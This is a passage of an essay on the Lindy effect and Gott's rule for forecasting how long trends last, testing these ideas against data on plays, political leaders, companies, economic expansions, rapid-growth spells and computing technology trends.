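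Dividing the decade into ever shorter trials lowers the probability toward 50%. In general, after t years without an event, the chance of s more years without one approaches 1/(1 + s/t). This is Gott's rule, derived here without assuming that the present is a random moment.

### A constant hazard of unknown size

Ord obtains a similar result in continuous time without shrinking the trials. Suppose a thing has a constant hazard rate k, and that k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. If k were known, the chance of surviving to age t would be e^(−kt). Averaging this over all the possible values of k gives

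S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

As t grows, the exponential term soon becomes negligible, so S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). Survival therefore falls roughly as 1/t, as in a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1. The hazard rate implied by the averaged curve starts at K/2 and falls towards 1/t.

For example, suppose a trend's hazard is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5 a year. A new trend has a 43% chance of lasting four years. One that has reached age seven has a 65% chance of lasting four more, and one that has reached seventeen has an 81% chance. Gott's rule gives almost the same figures for the two older trends, 64% and 81%, but no useful estimate for the new one.

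The averaged hazard falls because survival is evidence against high hazards. Surviving seven years is about 16 times as likely with a hazard of 0.1 a year as with a hazard of 0.5. A forecaster who initially thought the two hazards equally plausible should then strongly favour the lower one.

The same thing happens in a population that contains both kinds. Suppose 1,000 fragile trends each have a 50% chance of ending in any year, and 1,000 sturdy ones each have a 10% chance. Of the 2,000 trends, 30% end in the first year. Of those still running at the start of each later year, 24% end in the second year and 13% in the fifth. The rate falls because the fragile trends tend to end sooner and leave mostly sturdy ones, even though no individual trend has become safer.

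For example, someone who doesn't know which isotope a radioactive atom is should expect a longer remaining lifetime the longer the atom goes without decaying, although its chance of decaying in the next minute never changes. Ord describes this as a change in the observer and not in the object. If the observer identified the isotope and looked up its half-life, the atom's age would no longer affect the estimate.

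Ord also distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in recorded lifetimes, from an epistemic one, which appears in a rational person's estimates. Records can refute a claim about the empirical effect. The epistemic effect follows from a prior and a model, so records cannot refute it in the same way, though they can show that the prior was poor. A forecaster with a single trend and no records can appeal only to the epistemic effect.

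The uniform prior is still a choice, and alpha for large t depends on how much probability the prior gives to hazards very close to zero. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) describes Sozou's 1998 proposal of an exponential prior over an unknown hazard k. If the mean of that prior is μ, survival is exactly 1/(1 + μt), which again has an alpha of 1 in the long run. But alpha is 2 if the prior density is proportional to k near zero, which makes very low hazards less plausible, and one half if it is proportional to 1/√k, which makes them more plausible. Ord's argument improves on a prior over lifetimes by using a prior over hazards, since people often have some idea of how risky something is, but the forecaster must still say how plausible a near-zero risk is.

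### Hazards that rise with age

A Lindy effect can appear even when every individual thing becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Ord lets the hazard be k × t^β, where the exponent β is known and k is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to K. The cumulative hazard by age t is then k × t^(β+1)/(β + 1). Averaged over k as before, the probability of surviving to age t falls roughly as 1/t^(β+1), so alpha is β + 1.

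With β equal to 1, each thing's hazard doubles between ages 7 and 14, while the averaged hazard, which is about 2/t, halves. A forecaster could therefore know that a trend becomes riskier every year and still be right to expect more remaining time at 14 than at 7. Survival to 14 is evidence that the trend was one of the safer ones, and this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing.

The faster things age, though, the shorter their median remaining life is relative to their current age. It is 0.41 times the age when β is 1 and 0.19 times the age when β is 3. A hazard that falls with age makes the ratio larger. When β is −1/2, alpha is one half and the median remaining life is three times the age.

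### Where the effect fails

The effect fades if the hazard rises exponentially. Suppose the hazard is k × e^(ct), with k unknown and c known. The averaged survival curve then has an exponential tail, and the averaged hazard settles at c. If each trend's hazard doubled every five years, c would be 0.14 per year, and an old trend would have a mean remaining life of about seven years, whatever its exact age. Ord suggests this may explain why people show no Lindy effect. Human lifespans may have no fixed upper limit, only a hazard that rises exponentially in later life.

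A quantity growing by a constant percentage often needs money, power or materials that grow exponentially too, so the risk of the trend ending may rise with the quantity. If that risk is proportional to the quantity, but the constant of proportionality is unknown, averaging over possible values of the constant gives an even chance that the trend ends before the quantity next doubles. Gott's rule gives the same forecast when applied to a trend's level instead of its age. Proportional risk is a possible causal basis for that forecast, but a questionable one, because a trend may meet little resistance for years and then reach a limit.

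The effect also fades when the hazard cannot be close to zero. In the population of fragile and sturdy trends, the share that ends each year falls from 30% towards a floor of 10%. Similarly, a forecaster might have a nearly uniform prior but be certain that the hazard is at least 0.05 a year, perhaps because wars and financial crises can end any trend. The chance that a trend lasts four more years is then about 52% at age seven and 66% at seventeen, and it can never exceed 82%, however old the trend is.

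*How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* (Gurland and Sethuraman, 1994) shows that a group's hazard can fall even when most of its items age exponentially. In one example, 95% of the items have an exponentially rising hazard, and the other 5% have a constant and much lower one. The group's hazard begins to fall when about 90% of the items are still working. This is compatible with Ord's result, because every item in his population ages.

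Gurland and Sethuraman meant to warn engineers who pool failure data from different products to get a larger sample. The warning also applies to pooling trends in chips, batteries and crop yields. A falling hazard in the pooled data might mean that trends become safer with age, but it could also appear even if every trend became riskier.

### Taleb's account and the absorbing barrier

Taleb sees survival as a sign of robustness and connects the Lindy effect with what he calls antifragility, the capacity to gain strength from shocks and stress. His rule does not apply to people, because they are perishable. In a passage from *Antifragile* reproduced by Farnam Street (2012), a man of 41 can expect to live a little over 43 more years, and that figure falls by nearly a year for each year he lives.

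Taleb's own mathematics does not quite match the example of the man of 41, because he models perishable things with an exponential distribution, in which the expected remaining life is the same at every age. That distribution describes a radioactive atom, which does not age.

A trend that gained strength as it aged would show a Lindy effect. This might happen if suppliers built factories on the assumption that the trend would continue, or if engineers learned to solve the problems that threatened it. But a mixture of things with different risks can show the effect even if none of them gains strength, and Ord concludes that fragile things can show it as well as antifragile ones. Taleb's account includes some selection as well as gains in strength, since he remarks that the technologies prone to ageing are already dead.

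The two explanations differ over how widely the effect should apply. Taleb expects it at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. If winnowing causes the effect, a mixed group can show it even when none of its subgroups does, as with radioactive isotopes, which show it only when taken together. A forecaster who finds that technology trends in general last longer as they age therefore cannot assume the same of trends in chip performance.

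The explanations also differ in how a forecaster should use new information. If each trend has a constant hazard and trends differ only in how high it is, a forecaster who could measure a trend's hazard directly could ignore its age. Age still matters if trends become more robust over time, even to a forecaster who knew the hazard at the start. Ord notes that an observer could tell the explanations apart by inspecting each object closely or by repeating the same experiment on one object many times. Nobody can rerun the history of a technology, so close inspection is the only realistic option for trends.

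In an unpublished 2021 manuscript that Ord discusses, Taleb offers another mechanism. Everything starts with the same robustness, which then moves up and down at random with no tendency in either direction. Each thing ends when its robustness first falls to a fixed minimum, called an absorbing barrier. The robustness of things that have lasted a long time is mostly far above the barrier, so it will probably take a long time to fall back to it. Unlike in Ord's mixture, the survivors started no sturdier than the rest and lasted through luck.

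If such a random walk starts at distance x from the barrier and D measures how quickly the robustness wanders, *Slowest first passage times, redundancy, and menopause timing* (2022) gives the chance of surviving past t as erf(x/√(4Dt)), where erf is the error function. For large t this falls as 1/√t, so alpha is one half. The mean time to reach the barrier is infinite (*Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes*, 2025). Once a thing is old enough that its starting distance no longer matters, its median remaining life is three times its age, a much stronger Lindy effect than Gott's.

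The result holds only if robustness does not drift. *Slowest first passage times, redundancy, and menopause timing* shows that if robustness drifts towards the barrier, however slowly, survival eventually falls exponentially and the Lindy effect disappears. For a trend that steadily uses up cheap power or easy engineering improvements, such a drift seems more natural than a walk without drift. In that case, the rule that gives three times the age would be badly wrong.

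In his Google talk *Skin in the Game*, Taleb (2019) said that generations of mathematicians had modelled the Lindy effect with completely different models, all of which worked, and that the effect does not apply in every domain. Both remarks fit Ord's findings, and they imply that a forecaster can infer very little about the effect's cause from observing it.

### Calibration without accuracy

Suppose someone estimates the remaining life of each thing in a population once a year throughout its life, always using its current age as the estimate. Ord shows that half of the estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the distribution of lifetimes, because the estimate is too low during the first half of a life and too high during the second.

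The estimates are calibrated in this sense, but they can still be very inaccurate. In a population where everyone lives for exactly 80 years, the estimate gives a 10-year-old 10 more years when the truth is 70, and a 70-year-old 70 more years when the truth is 10. Half of the estimates are too low and half are too high, but the average error is 40 years, while someone who knew the lifespan would make no error.

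Gott's intervals behave the same way. Ord reports that Gott checked them against actuarial tables in 1996 and found that 96% of people should die within their 95% intervals, even though human lifetimes show no Lindy effect. Such a good score follows almost automatically from how the forecasts sample lives and how wide the intervals are, so it is not evidence that older things last longer.

As with Caves's pool of running plays, the guarantee applies to all the estimates together, not to those made at one known age. The estimates must also be spread evenly over each lifespan. If the forecaster ignores everyone under 20 in the population that lives to 80, two thirds of the remaining estimates are too high. The same bias occurs when nobody notices trends in their first years.

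Estimating the true median remaining life from the distribution of lifetimes is also calibrated, and it has the smallest average error of any estimate. For a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1, this median equals the age, so the simple estimate that remaining life equals age is accurate too. For other distributions the simple estimate is less accurate, but the forecaster can regain some of the lost accuracy by learning how long similar things have lasted.

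### Adding data on other trends

Suppose a forecaster has records of similar trends and believes that all of them, including the one in question, have the same constant but unknown hazard k. The records cover a total of E years, counted across all the trends, and n of the trends ended in that time. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The chance of seeing n endings in E years is proportional to k^n × e^(−kE).
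2. The trend in question has survived t years, which multiplies this by e^(−kt).
3. With a prior for k proportional to 1/k, the posterior density is proportional to k^(n−1) × e^(−k(E+t)).
4. Averaging the chance of s more years, e^(−ks), over this posterior gives **((E + t)/(E + t + s))^n**.

Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula for events in general, with a single observation period in place of E + t. They choose the 1/k prior because it does not depend on the unit of time. This prior gives equal weight to every doubling of the hazard, as Gott's prior does to every doubling of the lifetime.

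Suppose that five trends ended over 150 years of observation. A seven-year-old trend has a chance of (157/161)^5, or 88%, of lasting four more years, and a seventeen-year-old trend has a chance of (167/171)^5, or 89%. Gott's rule puts these chances at 64% and 81%. The extra ten years add 17 percentage points under Gott's rule but only one with these records, because ten years are a small addition to the 157 already observed. The dispute over whether a trend began in 2010 or 2020 would therefore hardly matter.

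The prior matters a little more. A uniform prior, which treats every hazard rate as equally likely instead of every doubling of the rate, raises the exponent to n + 1 and lowers the chances to 86% and 87%. The uniform prior also works when there are no records. With n and E both zero, it gives t/(t + s), which is Gott's rule again. The 1/k prior would make the trend certain to last for ever, because the exponent would be zero and the chance would always equal 1. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this absurd result by counting one imaginary event, which has the same effect as using the uniform prior.

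Their example of earthquakes in Chile shows how a forecast changes as it draws on more past events. In 2022, using only the fact that the last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more had struck about seven years earlier, they put the chance of another by the start of 2030 at 52%. The estimate rose to 62% when they used the last three earthquakes, and fell to 56% when they used fourteen, going back to 1906.

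Counting the records correctly can matter more than the prior. The 150 years should include the years so far from trends that are still running. Suppose the five trends that ended had lasted 60 years between them, and the others had contributed 90 years so far. Counting only the finished trends would set E to 60 and lower the chance for the seven-year-old trend from 88% to 75%. Leaving out short trends that nobody remembers would make the chance too high.

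The formula's most doubtful assumption is that all trends have the same hazard. Suppose we know from extensive records that the average hazard of new trends is 0.2 a year. If every trend has exactly that hazard, the chance of lasting four more years is 45% at any age. If hazards instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the chance is 75% after seven years and 85% after seventeen, because trends that have lasted longer tend to have lower hazards. Even with extensive records, then, a trend's age is unimportant only if hazards are similar across trends.

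## Tests on plays, governments, companies and economic expansions

Only records of real lifetimes can show whether the hazard for a given kind of thing falls, stays level or rises with age. Gott gathered several sets of these records to test his rule, and it passed nearly every time. But it would have passed most of those tests however the hazard changed with age.

### Gott's own tests

On 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper came out, Gott found 44 plays and musicals listed in the *New Yorker* as running on and off Broadway. He telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. His 95% interval for each show's remaining run was 1/39 to 39 times as long as it had already been open. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reported that 40 had closed, all within those limits. Ord gives a count from 2016 of 42 closures, again all within the limits.

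*Kiss of the Spider Woman* came close to falling outside the predicted range, because it had been open for only 24 days and ran for another 765, or 32 times its age. *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. All 42 forecasts were correct, which is slightly better than the expected 95%, but 42 independent forecasts that each have a 95% chance of success will all succeed about 12% of the time.

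Gott also listed the 313 heads of state and government who held office in independent countries on the same day. By July 2003 he could check the rule's predictions for 312 of them, assuming that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100. The predictions were right for 295 of the 312, or 94.6%.

*Rise and Fall*, a letter by the mathematicians Landsberg, Dewynne and Please published in *Nature* in September 1993, applied Gott's rule to Britain's Conservative government. The party had held power for 14 years, so the 95% interval for its remaining time in office ran from 4.3 months to 546 years. The Conservatives lost office 3.6 years later, in May 1997. British law required an election by that month, so a forecaster who knew the law could have named the most likely date for a defeat. Gott's rule gave only a 20% chance that the party would be out by then.

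Some of the other successes overlap. Gott counts one for the Democrats' control of the US House of Representatives, which was 14,024 days old, and another for their control of the Senate, which was 2,336 days old. Both ended 586 days later because the party lost both chambers in the same elections, so this is closer to one success than two.

Gott's predictions for Bill Clinton's presidency show how information other than age can narrow the interval. When Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Gott used the terms of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 72 and 4,295 days. He then added the constitutional limit of two terms and how often presidents had won re-election, died or resigned, which narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later, within all three intervals. The upper end of the last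 interval is about 12 times its lower end, compared with about 1,500 times for the interval based on age alone.

### Why the rule could hardly fail

In the earlier example of a population where everyone lives for exactly 80 years, Gott's 95% interval is wrong for children under two, who have more than 39 times their present age still to live, and for people over 78. It is right for everyone in between. The interval is therefore wrong for four years of each life, or 5%, so if a survey sampled all ages evenly, the interval would be right for exactly 95% of the people surveyed.

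As with Ord's calibration result for medians, the score would be the same for any other lifespan or mixture of lifespans. We can therefore infer from the 44 shows that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day on Broadway, but not whether a show that has run for ten years is less likely to close than one that opened last week.

Gott acknowledges that the rule works best for middle-aged people and less well for the very young and very old. A forecaster with a single trend needs to know how often the rule succeeds for trends of that age.

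A more demanding test would check whether half of the shows doubled their age, and whether this held separately for new and old shows. Gott's two accounts give full figures for only six of the 44. Four of the six doubled their age. The two that didn't, *Cats* and *The Will Rogers Follies*, were among the older ones. Gott picked these six as examples, so they aren't enough to answer either question.

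He does quote a result that concerns time in office directly, from *Of Time and Power* (1991) by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle. They studied 2,256 leaders and found that time already spent in power was the most reliable predictor of how much longer a leader would keep it. This fits the idea that the risk of losing power falls the longer a leader holds it, either because leaders entrench themselves or because weak leaders lose power early. The pattern can't hold everywhere, since term limits force a two-term American president out after eight years.

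### Six old dogs

Caves tested the rule at ages where he expected it to fail. In December 1999 he drew up a notarized list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Six were over ten years old, and for each he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not reach twice its current age.

By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of doubling its age, so taking all six bets would have earned him $3,000 on average, with an 11% risk of losing money overall. Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets". In mid-2008 Caves checked with the owners and found that all six dogs had died before doubling their age. If each dog had an independent even chance, the probability of this would be 1 in 64.

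Gott's defence appears in Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He said the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the whole list, and predicted that it would be right for about 95% of the 24 dogs. He later explained that it was likely to fail only for two puppies, Brandy and Koko, which might live for more than 39 times their age.

Gott is correct here, and he concedes most of Caves's argument. If he can identify the probable misses in advance from their ages, then a dog's age helps predict whether the rule will work for that dog. He also wrote that the rule should work for "your dog", but most owners know roughly how old their dog is.

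The bet doesn't show that the rule fails for things whose lifetimes nobody knows. Caves chose dogs because everyone knows how long they live.

### Two long waits in Chicago

Baseball is a fairer test, because there is no life table for losing streaks. In *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz 2000), a journalist and White Sox fan recalls asking Gott in 1996 when the team, which had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott replied that there was a 95% chance that it would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077, if it still existed.

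Caves compared this with the baseline he used for the Chicago Cubs, in which all 30 major-league clubs have the same chance of winning the title every year. Both teams won within nine seasons of the forecast. The table shows the chance that each team would win a title by the year it did. Caves calculated the White Sox figures, and the same method gives those for the Cubs.

| Team | Last title | Forecast made | Next title | Gott's rule | Equal chances |
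|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Sox | 1917 | 1996 | 2005 | 10% | 26% |
| Cubs | 1908 | 2008 | 2016 | 8% | 26% |

Titles this soon were unlikely under both methods, but less so under the equal-chances baseline. If the two waits are independent, the probability of both ending this quickly is about 7% with the baseline and less than 1% with Gott's rule.

Cleveland, the team the Cubs beat in 2016, had not won a title since 1948, and its wait continued. For a streak that was 48 years old in 1996, Gott's rule gives a 71% chance of another 20 years without a title, and the baseline gives 51%. Cleveland's record therefore counts slightly in favour of Gott's rule. But these are only two streaks, both famous, and a proper test would include every club in the league, starting from the same year.

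### Different rules for different lifetimes

Doubling the age is one of several prediction rules, and the best one depends on how lifetimes are distributed. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) collected real figures for film takings, poem lengths, human lifespans, pharaohs' reigns and other everyday quantities. They then asked people to predict a total from a partial figure, such as the full reign of a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years. They compared the answers with Bayesian forecasts that used the real distribution as the prior.

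Film takings and poem lengths roughly follow a power law, with many small values and a few enormous ones. Suppose the prior density for the total T falls as 1/T^γ, and the amount so far is equally likely to be any fraction of that total. The median forecast for the total is then 2^(1/γ) times the amount so far. Gott's rule of doubling the amount so far is the case where γ is 1.

The distribution of reign lengths peaks at short durations and has an exponential tail, with a density proportional to T × e^(−T/β) for a reign of total length T. The median forecast of T is then the time so far plus β × ln 2, which adds the same number of years however long the pharaoh has already ruled.

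Human lifespans follow a bell curve around a typical value. The best guess of a person's total lifespan hardly depends on their age while they are well short of that value. Once they are past it, the best guess is a little more than their current age, and the difference shrinks as they get older.

People's typical answers followed the right kind of rule in each case, although they overestimated the pharaohs' reigns. They didn't apply one rule to everything, so they evidently had some idea of how reigns differ from film takings.

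The model includes the step that Caves objects to. That step is correct if someone picks a pharaoh at random and then a moment in that pharaoh's reign, but not if they pick a random year in Egyptian history and ask who was on the throne. Correcting for this changes the numbers, but different distributions still require different rules.

### How listed companies die

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) used far more data than Gott did, drawing on the sales reports of 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%.

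Their main finding is that a company's risk of disappearing in a given year is roughly the same at any age. This holds in every business sector, and for mergers as well as other causes. Half of the companies disappear within about ten years. A company listed for five years and one listed for twenty therefore have about the same expected time left, whereas under Gott's rule the older one would have four times as long.

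The estimated half-life of a company depends on how the calculation treats companies that were still reporting when the records ended. Using only companies whose whole lives fell within the records gives seven years, which is too short because it leaves out the longest-lived companies. Including those still reporting raises the estimate to between 10.5 and 12 years, depending on the method.

Fewer companies disappear in their first few years on the market than a constant hazard would imply. Daepp and colleagues suggest that companies that manage to go public are already a select group, and that selling shares gives them money to keep operating. Earlier studies of factories and newspapers found instead that the risk was highest at the start. The difference may be partly because Daepp and colleagues measured age from listing instead of founding.

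The hazard seems to fall at high ages. One fitted curve in the paper gives the survival function 0.075 + 0.925 × e^(−0.074t), where the constant represents companies still alive at the end. Taken literally, this curve implies a hazard of 6.8% a year for new companies, 4.2% at age 30 and 1.7% at age 50. The figures for old companies are uncertain because the database records hardly any deaths before 1975. But the fit to data from 1975 onwards has an even larger surviving share, and Daepp and colleagues say that extremely long-lived companies may be more common than a constant hazard allows.

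The survival of very old companies supports the same conclusion. With a hazard of 0.1 a year, the paper calculates that 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach 100 years and none would reach 200, yet several in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006. A mixture of fragile and sturdy companies would explain both the ordinary half-life and the very old survivors. The paper does find that companies that start larger tend to last longer.

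### Do economic expansions die of old age?

An economic expansion is a period of growth between two recessions. It is much more like a trend than a company or a dog is, because it is a quantity rising until something changes. Economists have argued for decades about whether expansions become more fragile with age. Those who think they do argue that debts, shortages and bad investments build up, so ever smaller shocks can cause a recession.

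Rudebusch (2016) examined this question in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, when the American expansion that began in June 2009 was nearly seven years old. He used dates for the peaks and troughs of the US economy from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization. Since the Second World War, completed expansions had lasted from 12 months to 10 years.

To estimate hazards from these durations, he fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard is proportional to a power of age, as in Ord's model of ageing. He accounted for the current expansion being unfinished and for the lack of very short expansions in the data, since the bureau doesn't count an upturn as an expansion until it has lasted almost a year.

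The hazard for postwar expansions was nearly constant. An expansion that had lasted 50 months had about a 2% chance of ending in the next month and a 23% chance of ending in the next year. A statistical test could not reject a constant hazard. If the hazard is constant at 23% a year, the median remaining life is about two years and eight months, whatever the expansion's age.

The expansion he was writing about lasted another four years, until the pandemic ended it in February 2020 at 128 months. A constant 23% chance of ending each year gives a 35% chance of at least four more years, and Gott's rule gives 63%. The outcome fits Gott's rule slightly better, but one expansion is weak evidence for choosing between the two forecasts, and the pandemic had nothing to do with the expansion's age.

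Before the war, expansions did age. When Rudebusch applied the same method to the period from 1854 to 1938, the hazard rose with the length of the expansion. Diebold (2016), in *Hazard Functions for U.S. Expansions*, describes the prewar increase as sharp. In Sichel, Diebold and Rudebusch (1990), in *International Evidence on Business Cycle Duration Dependence*, prewar data for France, Germany and Great Britain generally gave the same result, with positive duration dependence in expansions but not in contractions. (Positive duration dependence means that the hazard rises with age.)

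Diebold and Rudebusch (1988), in *A nonparametric investigation of duration dependence in the American business cycle*, used tests that assume no particular shape for the hazard. They found some duration dependence in prewar expansions and in whole cycles, but little elsewhere. Sichel, in *Business cycle duration dependence*, assumed a specific family of hazard curves and found stronger evidence of duration dependence in prewar expansions, because some of the tests that assume no shape often miss the kind of dependence he detected. He also found that postwar contractions became more likely to end as they got older.

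Failing to find duration dependence is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, especially with so few cases. Only 11 postwar expansions had ended when Rudebusch wrote. By the standard formula for the precision of a Weibull fit, 11 lifetimes give a margin of error of almost 0.5 either way for the exponent on age in the hazard. A best estimate of no change would then be compatible with a hazard that falls by about a quarter as an expansion goes from 40 months to 80, or with one that rises by nearly 40%. Gott's rule implies that the hazard falls by half, which is outside even that wide range.

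Later work has not settled the question. Several economists have reported positive duration dependence in American expansions, contractions or both. Castro (2008), in *The duration of economic expansions and recessions*, modelled a group of industrial countries over fifty years. In his model, the chance that an expansion ends can depend on its age, leading indicators, investment, the price of oil and the length of the previous recession.

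This design is better for a forecaster because age may matter only as a proxy for something else. If old expansions tend to have weak investment, a model that includes only age will make age itself look like a risk. A forecaster who can see that investment is still strong should then worry less about an expansion's age.

### What changed after the war

The contrast between the two periods matters more for trends than either result alone. Rudebusch offers two explanations for it. Services make up a larger share of the postwar economy, so swings in stocks of unsold goods do less damage. More importantly, the federal government took on the job of preventing recessions and used its budget and interest rates to keep expansions going. The Employment Act of 1946 was a landmark in this change.

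Postwar recessions support this. If governments try harder to end a recession the longer it lasts, recessions should become more likely to end as they age, as Sichel found. Diebold allows that good luck could have produced the flat postwar hazard for expansions, but thinks the difference is too large and systematic for luck alone.

If the explanation is right, an expansion's hazard depends partly on whether anyone is able and willing to prolong it. The same could be true of a trend that an industry or a government works to maintain. Past trends would then be a poor guide to how long the present one will last if most of them had no such support, or if the present one were about to lose it.

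### Spells of very rapid growth

Spells of rapid national growth match trends more closely than economic expansions do. Like a trend, such a spell can end while the quantity is still growing, whereas an expansion ends only when the economy shrinks.

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, the economists Pritchett and Summers (2014) used statistical breaks in each country's growth of output per person to identify spells of growth above 6% a year. The median spell lasted nine years, and growth then typically dropped to around 2% a year, close to the world average. South Korea and Taiwan kept up their rapid growth for about three decades. China's spell, which began in 1977, was the longest and had not ended when they wrote.

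They disputed the common forecast that China and India would keep growing at close to their recent rates for decades. Such forecasts, they argued, ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), an earlier study by Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers, had found that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and in the next was only 0.1 to 0.3.

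Suppose the average country grows by 2% a year, growth rates vary equally in both decades, and the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and the next is 0.2. If a country grew by 7% a year in the last decade, it was five points above average. The best forecast for the next decade is a fifth of that, or one point, above average, which gives 3% a year, while extending the past trend gives 7%.

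A country usually reaches 7% growth through a combination of lasting strengths and temporary luck, and the luck runs out. This is a reason to expect a slowdown whatever the trend's age. Two trends of the same age can therefore have different prospects if one has a normal growth rate for its kind and the other an extreme one. Age still matters indirectly, because luck tends to average out over time, so twenty years at 7% are better evidence of lasting strengths than five years are.

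The data contain fewer than thirty of these spells, so it is hard to tell how their hazard changes with age. A constant hazard with a median of nine years would let about one spell in ten reach thirty years, or roughly three, which matches the three that did (South Korea, Taiwan and China). But the method for dating the breaks doesn't allow spells shorter than eight years. If half of the spells that lasted eight years were over by the ninth, the hazard at that point was very high, and it must have fallen steeply afterwards for any to reach thirty.

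The second reading resembles Ord's mixture of fragile and sturdy things, with a few East Asian economies as the sturdy ones. Gott's rule would still fit poorly, because it gives an eight-year-old spell an 89% chance of reaching nine years, while the actual chance appears to be about 50%. Some of that early peak may also come from the method, since a procedure that sets a minimum spell length can stretch shorter bursts of growth to meet it.

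China's growth per person has since slowed, falling below 6% on official figures in 2019, when the spell was about 42 years old. Under Gott's rule, the spell would have had an 88% chance in 2014 of lasting at least another five years, so it ended early by that standard. But the slowdown was gradual, and growth did not immediately settle near the 2% that followed most other spells.

### Which way the hazard runs

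| Kind of thing | Hazard as age rises | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People and dogs, past youth | Rises | None that matters here |
| Political leaders | Falls | Term limits override it |
| Listed companies | Roughly constant, then probably falls | Few reliable records of old companies |
| US expansions, 1854–1938 | Rises | A different economy from today's |
| US expansions since 1945 | Roughly constant | Only 11 completed cases by 2016 |
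| US recessions since 1945 | Rises | Few cases |
| National growth above 6% a year | Constant or falling | Few cases, and none under eight years |

Gott's shows and the baseball streaks are missing from the table because nobody has broken down their results by age.

For the three kinds of thing most like trends, the average hazard matters more than how it changes with age. A seven-year-old American expansion has about a 35% chance of lasting four more years at the postwar rate. A listed company of the same age has a 77% chance according to the fitted curve, and a spell of rapid growth has a 73% chance, assuming a constant hazard and a median duration of nine years. Gott's rule gives 64% for all three. Ten more years of age would raise the company's chance by only three percentage points. A forecaster therefore gains much more from knowing which of these things a trend resembles than from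 dating its start exactly.

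## How long technology laws have lasted

Technologies that improved at a steady rate until something changed resemble a forecaster's problem more closely than companies or recessions do. Nobody keeps a complete list of them, so the table below collects ten well-documented trends. The last column shows how many times each quantity doubled.

| Trend | Period | Growth a year | How it ended | Main cause | Years | Doublings |
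|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine efficiency | early 1700s–1850 | 3% | Slowed | Limits of heat engines and materials | 120 | 5 |
| Accuracy of mechanical clocks | 1300s–1920s | 2% | Sped up | Electrical and atomic clocks | nearly 600 | 19 |
| Airspeed record | 1906–1965 | 8% | Almost stopped | Little demand for more speed | 59 | 6 |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1946–about 2004 | 59% | Slowed | Chip voltages stopped falling fast enough | 58 | 39 |
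| Components per chip | 1959–1975 | 100% | Slowed | Easy design gains ran out | 16 | 16 |
| Transistors per chip | 1975–now | 40% | Still running in 2026 | – | 51 so far | 25 so far |
| Processor clock speed | 1971–2004 | 29% | Almost stopped | Heat | 33 | 12 |
| Memory (DRAM) per chip | about 1978–1998 | 59% | Slowed | Manufacturing difficulties | 20 | 13 |
| Memory (DRAM) per chip | 1998–2006 | 41% | Slowed | Manufacturing difficulties | 8 | 4 |
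| Disk capacity per dollar | about 1981–2011 | 80% | Slowed | Floods, then slower technical progress | 30 | 26 |

The figures for steam engines and clocks come from Lienhard (1979), *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*. He thought rates stay steady because engineers and their customers get used to a certain percentage improvement in each device and don't demand or absorb more. The two slowest trends lasted the most years, but the number of doublings they went through was not unusual.

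Chips and memory appear twice because their growth rates changed. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. By the definition used here, the first version of Moore's law ended after 16 years, although people usually describe the law as unbroken and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) says it has lasted more than 50.

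### Clock speed and transistor counts

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. Intel's first single-chip microprocessor, released in November 1971, had 2,300 transistors and ran at up to 740 kHz, according to *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), a database of 790 processors. Both numbers rose for the next three decades, and by 2004 the fastest chips ran at about 3.5 GHz. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported in December 2026 that AMD's desktop chips had topped out at 5.7 GHz since 2022. Clock speed has therefore grown by only about 2% a year since 2004. If it had kept growing at its 1971–2004 rate, chips would now run at nearly 1,000 GHz.

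The two trends had risen together thanks to a method of shrinking transistors that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard set out in 1974. Rounded figures from Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* show how it worked. Every two or three years:

1. Engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip.
2. Each unit of energy paid for 2.8 times as many switching events, because smaller transistors need less charge and can run at a lower voltage.
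3. At an unchanged clock speed, the new chip therefore needed only 2/2.8, or 71%, of the old chip's power.
4. Designers could spend the saving on a clock that ran 1.4 times as fast.

Later generations gained only a factor of 2 in switching events per unit of energy. Doubling the number of transistors used up that gain, so clock speed could not increase without raising power. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that power matters because all the electrical energy that enters a chip leaves it as heat, which must be removed.

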